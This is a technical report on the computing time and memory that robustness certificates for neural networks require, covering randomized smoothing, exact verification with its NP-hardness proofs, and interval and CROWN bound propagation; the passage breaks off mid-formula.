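# The Computing Cost of Certified Robustness: Verification Time, Sampling Memory and the Limits on Large Models

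## What a robustness certificate guarantees and how its cost is counted

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that no change smaller than a stated size can alter a machine-learning model's answer for a particular input. The demand for such guarantees dates from 2013 and 2014, when two groups of researchers reported that image classifiers with good test scores could fail on pictures that look identical to ones they classify correctly. A change chosen to cause such a failure is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is an adversarial example. Many defences have since made these perturbations harder to find, but stronger attacks have broken many of those defences. A certificate instead uses a proof to rule out perturbations below the stated size for one input. The proof takes computing time and memory, and certificates for large inputs and large models remain rare. Judging whether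 these computing demands are the reason requires a precise definition of what a certificate covers and a consistent way to count the time and memory used.

### Measuring a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these from 0–255 to 0–1. A perturbation adds an amount to each number, and a norm measures the overall size of those additions as a single number.

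The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single addition. A limit of 8/255, common in work on CIFAR-10, lets every colour value change by up to eight brightness levels at once. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared additions. An attacker limited by L2 size can concentrate the change in one place or spread it thinly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 size of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel, 80 levels to ten pixels, or 8 levels to 1,000 pixels. Radii in the two norms are not interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by eight levels gives an L2 size of about 1.7.

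The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. The first is designed to limit how fast its scores can change as the picture changes, and its certificate for this picture reaches an L2 radius of about 0.24. This radius allows one colour value to change by 61 levels, or all of them to change by about one. The second network is an ordinary ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers. Its score for the winning class starts 10.2 ahead of the nearest rival, but that lead disappears at a distance of about 0.07. A large lead is weak evidence of robustness unless one also knows how quickly it can shrink.

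### What the guarantee covers

A certificate of radius r at input x guarantees that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ of size at most r, where f(x) is the class that the model predicts on x. The certified radius r is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example, and it can be much smaller than that distance. When a method issues no certificate, either a harmful perturbation exists or the method was too weak to rule one out.

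A certificate guarantees that a model's prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate only ensures that it will make the same mistake on every similar picture. The central complaint of *Position* (2025), a paper on certificates and security, is that the word "certified" suggests an absolute gain in security, and an operator who believes it may see no need for other protection. To account for correctness as well, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate at a chosen radius. This figure is meaningful only when the radius and norm are given. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

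In deployment, the input that arrives may already be perturbed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the system computes a certificate around the input it received. If an attacker moved the original by no more than r, the original lies within r of the received input, so a certificate of radius r around the received input shows that the two get the same answer. Without a certificate, the system abstains.

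### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Attacking a model takes less computation than certifying it. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input step by step in the direction that most increases the model's loss, keeps it within the allowed radius, and restarts from other random points. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust around that input at that radius, but a failed search means only that PGD found none with those settings.

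On networks small enough to verify exactly, researchers can measure how often an attack misses adversarial examples. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this for classifiers of handwritten digits in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For a network trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations of 0.4, PGD produced errors on 39.22% of the test images. The exact figure was 48.98%, so PGD missed an existing adversarial example for almost one image in ten. For a network of the same design at a radius of 0.1, the figures were much closer, at 4.11% and 4.38%. An attack can therefore give a good estimate of the exact error, but the user can't tell from its output whether it has.

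For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to be wrong at chosen points and right nearly everywhere around them. They kept only the points that neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, nor AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, could find. This left 206 known adversarial examples. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the chosen points lay on average less than 0.001 from the boundary of the region with the right answer, so the regions with the wrong answer are small enough for a search to miss easily.

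Their purpose was to test the software that issues proofs, and three of the four verifiers they tried "proved" properties that were false. One cause was a bug, since fixed, in a library shared by two of the tools, which handled a certain averaging layer as if its window always moved by exactly the window's width. Rounding is harder to deal with, because the proofs mostly concern exact real numbers, whereas the network and often the verifier compute with finite precision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had to choose one software version and one execution platform as the reference, and they concede that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the implementation. A certificate is far stronger evidence than a failed attack, but it can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug or rounds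 differently from the network.

### Networks and verifiers

Most of the theory concerns networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers. A network's depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of units in a layer. In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. Each ReLU has two linear pieces, so the whole network is a piecewise linear function. If the allowed perturbations keep a unit's sum on one side of zero, the unit behaves as a linear function and is easy to handle. A unit whose sum can take either sign is called an unstable neuron, and most of the work of verification comes from these neurons.

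A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and tries to prove that the prediction cannot change within that radius. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample. An incomplete verifier proves some true properties and returns "unknown" for the rest. The distinction is less sharp in practice because, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier under a time limit also leaves some questions open, though extending the limit can settle more of them. In VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, each problem has a timeout. The timeouts for one benchmark may total at most six hours, enough for 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each, and the available GPUs have 16 or 24 GB of memory.

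### Four routes to a certificate

Exact verification, also called complete verification, expresses the network and the permitted perturbations as one system of constraints. This system is either passed to a solver or split into cases by branch and bound, which separates the positive and negative cases of each unstable neuron until every branch is settled. The problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of branches doubles with each additional unstable neuron.

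Bound propagation trades completeness for speed. It starts from the range of each input value and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's value. The certificate holds if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. In the simplest version, the ranges are intervals. *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), counts four matrix–vector products per layer for this version, about the same order of work as running the network, but on ImageNet the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything useful. Tighter versions track how each unit depends on earlier ones, which requires a coefficient matrix and makes the work grow with the cube of the width instead of the square.

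Randomized smoothing changes how a network's answer is computed without changing the network itself. The program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the base classifier on every copy and takes a majority vote. The larger the majority, the larger the radius that a theorem guarantees. The theorem does not depend on the architecture, so the base classifier can be any size. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who certifies by voting but then answers with one ordinary run of the base classifier has no guarantee.

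The remaining method builds the guarantee into the network by keeping its Lipschitz constant known and small. This constant is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. The winning class's lead over the runner-up then directly gives a certified radius, so a single run of the network produces both the answer and its certificate. Training is harder, because the network must learn to produce large leads while its Lipschitz constant stays small.

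Three of these routes give deterministic guarantees, meaning a certificate is never wrong, barring bugs and rounding errors. Smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee because the program can only estimate the vote from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues limit the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate to 0.1% for each input, however hostile the input. At that limit, 10,000 certificates would include an average of ten false ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a marginal guarantee, which is weaker but takes much less computation. It limits the average share of future inputs on which the system approves an answer that a perturbation has flipped, for example to 5%, but does not limit the chance of error for any particular input. A figure such as "95%" or "99.9%" attached to a certificate can therefore refer to either kind of probability.

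### Four entries on the bill

The forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, is the most portable unit of computation because it allows comparison across machines and model sizes. In an ImageNet comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues at an L2 radius of 0.14, smoothing took 2,000 forward passes per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it, and reached a certified accuracy of 56.08%. A network with a built-in Lipschitz constant took one pass and reached 35.0%. The two used different architectures, so the gap may not be due to the method alone, but this tradeoff between computation and accuracy is typical.

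Counting forward passes misses part of the cost. A solver that works through branches isn't running the network in the usual sense, and linear bounds need storage that an ordinary run doesn't. This report therefore lists peak GPU memory, the most that a computation occupies at any moment, separately. A slow job eventually finishes, but a job that exceeds the GPU's memory stops unless it can be split into smaller pieces.

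Wall-clock time measures how long the user waits, and it is meaningful only when the hardware is also given. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, using 100 noisy copies to guess the class and 100,000 to establish the radius. Time isn't exactly proportional to the number of passes through the network. Predictions with 100 copies on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, so a thousand times as many passes took roughly 700 times as long. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models that label every pixel, because memory limits how many copies the GPU can process together and the statistical tests add time that depends on the size of the image. In that paper, smoothing took about 600 times as long per image to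 match a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant.

The last item to count is the accuracy lost on ordinary, unperturbed inputs. Cohen's team had to add more noise to certify larger radii, and standard accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% to 44% as they quadrupled the noise level. This loss doesn't show up in measurements of GPU use, but it affects the system's answers to all inputs, including the great majority that no one attacks.

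### Paying once and paying at every query

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) distinguishes between certification during training, after training and when the model is used. The first two take place before deployment, and an operator can spread their computing time over months of service. Certification during use runs with each prediction and usually has to be fast.

Offline verification suits a fixed network. The owner picks a set of inputs, runs the verifier overnight and then deploys the network unchanged, with no extra computation per answer. Tjeng and colleagues verified a complete digit test set in about ten hours on eight CPUs, roughly as long as it took to train the network on a GPU. Each image is a separate problem, so adding machines shortens the run. The owner gets a certificate for each chosen input and, from these, an estimate of certified accuracy. A new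 photograph will almost never fall within the tiny certified radius of a test image, so the individual certificates will almost never cover it. The estimate applies in deployment only if the inputs there resemble the test set, and *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) notes that this is hard to ensure when an adversary chooses some of them.

Certifying each query removes that assumption, but the system then needs a fallback for inputs without a certificate, such as a human reviewer. An attacker can craft inputs that all go to the fallback. Even without an attacker, the abstention rate depends on the computing budget. The smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies of each input and 1% of the time with 10,000.

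Smoothing certificates can be computed in advance for a test set, but the smoothed classifier is defined by a vote over random samples, so it must still sample for every query. A prediction alone may need 100 passes, and a certified one 100,000. At 110 seconds each, certifying the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would occupy one such card for about 64 days; Cohen's team certified 500. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) observe in *LipNeXt* that most evaluations of smoothing still use 1,000 images or fewer. By contrast, networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant require more work in training and lose some accuracy, but certification then adds no computation to each query.

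| Route | Kind of guarantee | What drives the cost | When it is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | Deterministic; complete if given enough time | Number of unstable neurons, with exponential growth in the worst case | Before deployment, for each chosen input |
| Bound propagation | Deterministic; incomplete | Depth and width; for linear bounds, also the memory for coefficient matrices | Usually before deployment, for each chosen input; plain intervals are fast enough for every query |
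| Randomized smoothing | Probabilistic; incomplete | Number of noisy copies times the cost of one forward pass | At every query: some copies for an answer, far more for a certificate |
| Built-in Lipschitz constant | Deterministic; incomplete | Training under the constraint, and the accuracy it costs | Mostly in training; one forward pass per query |

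## Estimating whether exact verification will finish

Exact verification of a single input can take a second or run past any time limit. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases the verifier has to examine, so the number of unstable neurons is a better starting point for estimating whether verification will finish than the size of the network, which is a poor predictor.

### Counting the cases

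Suppose the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, depending on the perturbation. This range crosses zero, so the unit is unstable and the verifier has to consider two cases, one for each of the unit's linear pieces. A unit whose sum stays between 0.5 and 2 adds no cases. A larger perturbation radius widens these ranges, and more of them cross zero, so the number of unstable units depends on the input and the radius as well as on the network.

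A network with k unstable neurons has up to 2^k combinations of cases, with one case per neuron. For all the inputs that fit a given combination, the network is a linear function. Finding the smallest lead of the predicted class over a rival is then a linear program, which means minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Each combination is therefore fairly quick to check, but forty unstable neurons can give 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. At 100,000 combinations a second, checking them all would take 127 days for one input at one radius.

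| Unstable neurons | Cases | Time at 100,000 cases a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 10 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 3 hours |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 127 days |
| 50 | 1.13 quadrillion | 357 years |
| 60 | 1.15 quintillion | 365,000 years |

A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more unstable neurons in the same time. But Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. Stable units don't count towards that limit, so a large network with few unstable neurons can be easy to verify.

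### Leaving most of the cases out

Branch and bound tries to settle many cases at once. The program first computes a guaranteed lower limit on the predicted class's lead over the other classes across all allowed perturbations. If that limit is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's sum is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. Each subproblem covers fewer inputs and has one fewer unstable neuron, so its lower limit is usually higher. The program closes every subproblem whose limit is positive and splits the others again. If it finds an actual input that the network misclassifies, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

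The program saves time by closing branches early. With 40 unstable neurons, a branch that it closes after ten splits contains up to 2^30 cases, about a billion, that it doesn't have to check individually. Splitting on one neuron can also make some others stable, because fixing its sign restricts the inputs and so narrows the other neurons' ranges.

A mixed-integer program states the same problem in a form that general-purpose solvers accept. It is a linear program in which some variables can take only whole values. Sälzer and Lange write out the encoding for a ReLU unit with weighted sum a and output y. They add a variable s for the negative part that the unit cuts off, and a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

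a = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺(1 − z), s ≤ M⁻z

M⁺ and M⁻ are constants chosen so that a always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If z = 0, the last constraint forces s to be 0, so y = a and the neuron is active. If z = 1, the fourth constraint forces y to be 0 and the neuron is inactive. The program needs one binary variable for each unstable neuron and none for stable ones, so a solver may again have to check 2^k combinations.

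The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then branches on the switches. The quality of this first answer depends on the two constants. For the unit whose sum ranges from −1 to 2, the correct output at a = 0 is 0, but the relaxed program allows outputs up to 2/3 with M⁻ = 1 and M⁺ = 2. If the user sets both constants to 10 to be safe, it allows outputs up to 5. Looser constants mean more branching, so it is worth computing tight ranges before calling the solver. The verifier α,β-CROWN computes such ranges and then calls a solver for smaller networks, according to Ladner and colleagues, and otherwise runs branch and bound with its own bound propagation on a GPU.

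### How many cases a solved instance needs

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, measured how far the actual work can fall below 2^k. Their program, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives each ReLU unit one variable for its input sum and one for its output, and lets the output temporarily differ from the ReLU of the input while it searches for a counterexample. When it finds a unit with such a mismatch, it changes one of the two variables and then fixes whatever else the change broke. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times.

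In a small example, a network has one input and two hidden units. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5 and adjusts one hidden unit's output to match. It then raises the sum entering that unit, and finally the network's input, to 0.5. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found an answer without a split.

The main test used 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, so there are at most 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases to check. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks with about 1.5 million splits, averaging 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network. The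 deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, and a full tree of that depth would have 141 trillion branches. Another property, about an aircraft directly ahead, needed only about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network.

Katz and colleagues attribute much of this to tighter bounds. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, they often saw the bounds settle all the others. The program also analyses conflicts. If a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the fifth, the program can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their alternatives.

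These figures cover only the runs that finished. Reluplex timed out on the other four networks for the first property, and on the only network tested for another property. It also made only about two to four splits a second on most properties, far below the 100,000 cases a second assumed above. Current programs that process many branches together on a GPU are much faster, but measuring the rate in a trial run is better than guessing it.

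General-purpose solvers did worse than Reluplex on eight simpler questions about two of these networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi answered three in about a second and timed out on the other five. Its logs recorded splits only on those five. Two of the four logic solvers answered two questions each, and the others answered none.

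Reluplex is fast partly because it uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded, instead of exact fractions, which are usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation when the error passed one millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct proof.

They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once instead of around one chosen input. This requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input, which doubles the number of ReLU units and squares the maximum number of cases. Fewer neurons are also stable, because the inputs are no longer confined to a small region. They managed such proofs only on small networks.

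### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Better software can reduce the number of cases, but there is strong evidence that no program can be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input that satisfies given linear constraints and leads to an output that satisfies others. It is in NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample. It is complete for NP because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP, including many in scheduling, routing and logic for which no such algorithm is known. A robustness certificate corresponds to the answer "no", and no known kind of evidence for that answer is always short and quick to check.

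The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to find values that make at least one entry in every clause true. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses this example:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

The aim is to build a network for which a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, describe a compact way to do this. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets one ReLU unit, which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the three clauses above, these units are:

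- ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)
- ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause units, so it equals 1 only if every clause unit outputs 0. The inputs (0, 1, 1, 0) satisfy the formula and give y₁ = 1. With (1, 0, 1, 0), the second clause fails, its unit outputs 1, and y₁ falls to 0.

This is not yet enough, because the inputs can also be fractions. If every input is 0.5, the three entries of any clause add up to 1.5, all the clause units output 0, and the network accepts every 3-SAT formula, including those without a solution. To exclude fractions, Manino and colleagues use the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1). Up to x = 0.5, the ReLU is zero and the expression equals x, which is zero only at x = 0. Above 0.5, it equals x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is zero only at x = 1. The second output, y₂, is the sum of this expression over all the variables.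 No term can be negative, so y₂ is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. With all four inputs at 0.5, y₂ is 2 and the network rejects them.

The formula thus has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. Writing down the network takes little time, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units, one for each clause and two for each variable. Of each variable's two units, one computes ReLU(2x − 1) and the other passes x on unchanged. The example has 4 inputs and 11 hidden units. The four units that pass x on are always stable and the other seven are unstable, so the ceiling is 2^7 = 128 cases. But 16 cases are enough, so 2^k can overstate the work even in a network built to be hard. Once the verifier has split the four ReLU(2x − 1) units, the condition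 y₂ = 0 fixes every input at 0 or 1, which determines all the clause units.

Manino and colleagues used the construction to make 96 test problems called SAT ReLU networks, with 5 to 144 variables and one to six clauses per variable. The largest has 144 inputs and 1,152 hidden units. They built the problems so that every answer was known in advance. For half of them, they chose a solution first and added only clauses that it satisfies. For the rest, they started from the contradiction "X₁ and not X₁" and repeatedly replaced a clause with two copies, one with a new variable added and the other with that variable's negation added, which keeps the formula unsolvable. As in SoundnessBench, known answers make it possible to catch a verifier that reports a false proof. VNN-COMP also has a SAT ReLU benchmark.

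The original proof by Katz and colleagues had two gaps. First, they tried to exclude fractions by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be no larger than a small number ε, but every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition. Sälzer and Lange noticed the error and replaced the expression, as did Manino's team. The second gap was in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Guessing a counterexample and running the network on it is not enough, because the guess might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each ReLU unit is on and solve the resulting linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of manageable length. This closes the second gap, so the theorem still holds.

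They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer of 2v + c units and a single output. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds v/2, and it reaches v/2 only if the formula has a solution. These inputs form an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every coordinate is 0.5, and the output at that point is 0. If a classifier changes its answer when the output reaches v/2, it is robust at that point and radius exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking robustness in an L-infinity ball is therefore no easier in the worst case than verification in general. With more layers, the problem stays NP-hard even if the weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

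### Width, depth and the number of inputs

The ceiling of 2^k counts every combination of cases, including many that no input can produce. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches between its two cases along a straight line in the plane of inputs. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, compared with the ceiling of 2^100, or about 10^30. With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and the number of regions created by n neurons grows at most like n^d.

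Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) extend this count to deeper networks in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Within each region, the first hidden layer is linear, so the neurons of the second layer again switch along hyperplanes and cut the region into at most about n^d pieces. Every further hidden layer does the same. Their algorithm lists all the regions and solves linear programs in each, and its running time is

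n^((ℓ − 1)d) · poly(N)

where n is the width, meaning the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer, and d is the number of inputs. N is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the constraints, and poly(N) is some fixed power of it. The number of layers ℓ includes the output layer, so there are ℓ − 1 hidden layers. The result covers any region of inputs and any set of acceptable outputs that linear inequalities can describe, including robustness in the L-infinity norm.

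For a fixed depth and number of inputs, verification time is therefore polynomial in the width, which helps only if the exponent is small. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies the number of regions by at most about four. With five inputs and six hidden layers, as in the ACAS Xu networks, the exponent is 30, and doubling the width can multiply the number by a billion. If their 300 neurons are spread evenly, the formula allows about 9 × 10^50 regions, which is far fewer than 2^300 but still too many to check. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, and with 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer, n^d is much larger than 2^1,000, so 2^k is the better estimate. Counting regions is useful mainly for controllers and other networks with few inputs.

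A better algorithm is unlikely to remove d from the exponent. Froese and colleagues base this conclusion on the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^o(v), where o(v) stands for anything that grows more slowly than v. They study whether a network with a single output gives a positive value for at least one input. This is a special case of verification, because a "no" answer proves that the output never exceeds zero, so any lower bound on the time also holds for verification in general. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can answer the question in time ρ(d) · N^o(d) for any function ρ. This holds for networks with any fixed number of layers, provided at least one is hidden. The power of N therefore has to grow in proportion to d, and an algorithm cannot confine the effect of extra inputs to a separate factor.

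The argument for one hidden layer starts with a graph whose nodes have k colours, and the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour, and each node has its own number. Each input adds up to one point to the output if it is close to the number of a node of its colour. Each pair of inputs adds up to one more if their sum is close to the sum of two connected nodes' numbers. The numbers come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so a sum identifies one pair of nodes. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if the graph contains the required nodes and stays at or below 5 otherwise. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, the time needed to find such nodes has k, which is also the number of inputs, in its exponent.

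Using a small radius does not avoid the lower bound in general, because the bound holds even for networks without biases, the constants that each unit adds to its sum. Halving all the inputs to such a network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to zero.

Depth can make verification hard even with a single input. Froese and colleagues encode the choice of k variables in the digits of one number. Successive layers extract one digit each, and the rest of the network evaluates a formula. If the depth is unlimited, the problem with one input is NP-hard, and under the same hypothesis the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network with one input and at most three units per layer. It writes an assignment as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true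 and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. The network then checks the clauses one by one. This result concerns only inputs of that form and does not by itself cover the usual question about every number in an interval.

### Adding noise to the weights

The networks in these proofs have very precise weights, and the difficulty may depend on that precision. Similarly, the simplex method can be extremely slow on specially designed problems, but after small random changes to the numbers in any problem, its expected running time is polynomial. Smoothed analysis, the study of running time under such changes, helps explain why the method works well in practice.

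Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that verification has no such general guarantee. In the paper's model, an adversary picks a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent random noise. If randomized algorithms cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time, as most researchers believe, then no verifier that is always correct and always reaches an answer has a polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might pick. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each hidden unit has at most three inputs. The noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1.

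The proof needs a network whose answer stays the same when noise is added. Soltanalian starts from a stronger fact about 3-SAT. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas with a full solution from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. A network with four ReLU units per clause turns this difference into a gap in its largest output. With 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 for the first kind of formula and at most 180 for the second, so a threshold of 190 leaves a margin of 10 on either side. The total effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses, as the margin does, but at this noise level it stays below the margin except with a probability of at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses. The noisy network therefore almost always gives the same answer as the original, so a fast verifier for noisy networks could distinguish the two kinds of formula.

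A simpler reduction, in which a single unsatisfied clause changed the output by a fixed amount, would not have been enough because the combined noise from thousands of weights could hide that change. For the same reason, the proof covers only small noise and does not show that verification stays hard when the noise is large enough to overwhelm the margin.

### Making an estimate for a trained network

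The hard networks in these proofs all encode a formula or a graph, and none were trained on data. The theorems rule out a method that is fast for every network, but they leave open whether the networks people train are mostly easy or mostly hard to verify. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorems also don't give a running time for any particular network, because they describe how running time grows with problem size. The ACAS Xu results show that a trained network with 300 ReLU units can need only thousands of splits, but these networks are controllers with five inputs, so they are weak evidence about image classifiers.

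An estimate for a given network therefore has to come from measurements. A quick way is to compute bounds at the intended radius for a sample of inputs and count the unstable neurons for each. If the bounds already prove robustness for an input, no search is needed. With up to about 30 unstable neurons, even a search through every case may finish within hours, provided the program handles 100,000 cases a second. With several hundred, a complete search is impossible, and the count is not enough to predict whether verification will finish, because that depends on how early the program can close branches.

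Verification time can depend heavily on the radius. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test one ACAS Xu network around five points. At one point, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for 0.1. Increasing the radius tenfold made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. At another point, Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove robustness at 0.025 but only 24 seconds to find a counterexample at 0.05. Time can fall once the radius is large enough to include counterexamples, because the program can stop at the first one.

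Verification time also varies widely between inputs at the same radius. For one of the 2026 contest's benchmarks, described by Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For every classifier, some images took less than 10 seconds and others were still unsettled at the limit. An average over only the images that finish is misleading, because it leaves out those that determine whether the whole job will finish.

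A trial run on a random sample of inputs is more informative if the user records how many are proved, refuted and unsettled after 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds. A longer time limit is probably worthwhile if many more inputs are settled at each step, and probably not if hardly any are. When the program can't close branches early, each further level of splits doubles the number of branches, so ten times as much computing time takes the search only about three levels deeper.

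## Estimating the time and GPU memory of bound propagation

Bound propagation accounts for much of the computing in such a trial run. A verifier must compute a guaranteed range for every neuron before it can identify the unstable ones, and branch and bound repeats this calculation on every branch. The number of branches is hard to predict, but a user can calculate the time and memory for one round of bounds by hand from the network's dimensions. For large networks, GPU memory is often the limit rather than running time.

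### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. At the input, these are the pixel's value minus and plus the radius. To get through a layer with weights W and biases b, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, convert each range into a midpoint μ = (l + u)/2 and a half-width r = (u − l)/2, and compute

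μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every sign made positive. The new range runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU unit simply acts on both ends, so a range from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2.

This takes two matrix–vector products per layer, so the whole calculation needs about as much computation as two forward passes. The version in the survey by Li, Xie and Li uses twice as many products. Little memory is needed beyond the weights, and even a layer of 3.2 million neurons adds only 26 MB.

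Interval bounds can be loose because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows this with two neurons, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, whose inputs lie between −1 and 1. Both neurons range from −2 to 2, so when the next layer computes z = y₁ + y₂, intervals give z a range of −4 to 4. But x₂ cancels out of the sum, leaving z = 2x₁, so the true range is −2 to 2. For z to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second.

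### CROWN and the backward pass

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each output from below and above by linear functions of the input. CROWN carries formulas through the network instead of ranges, so terms like x₂ can cancel.

ReLU units are not linear, so CROWN encloses each unstable one between two straight lines. If the unit's sum x lies between l and u, then

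ax ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any a between 0 and 1

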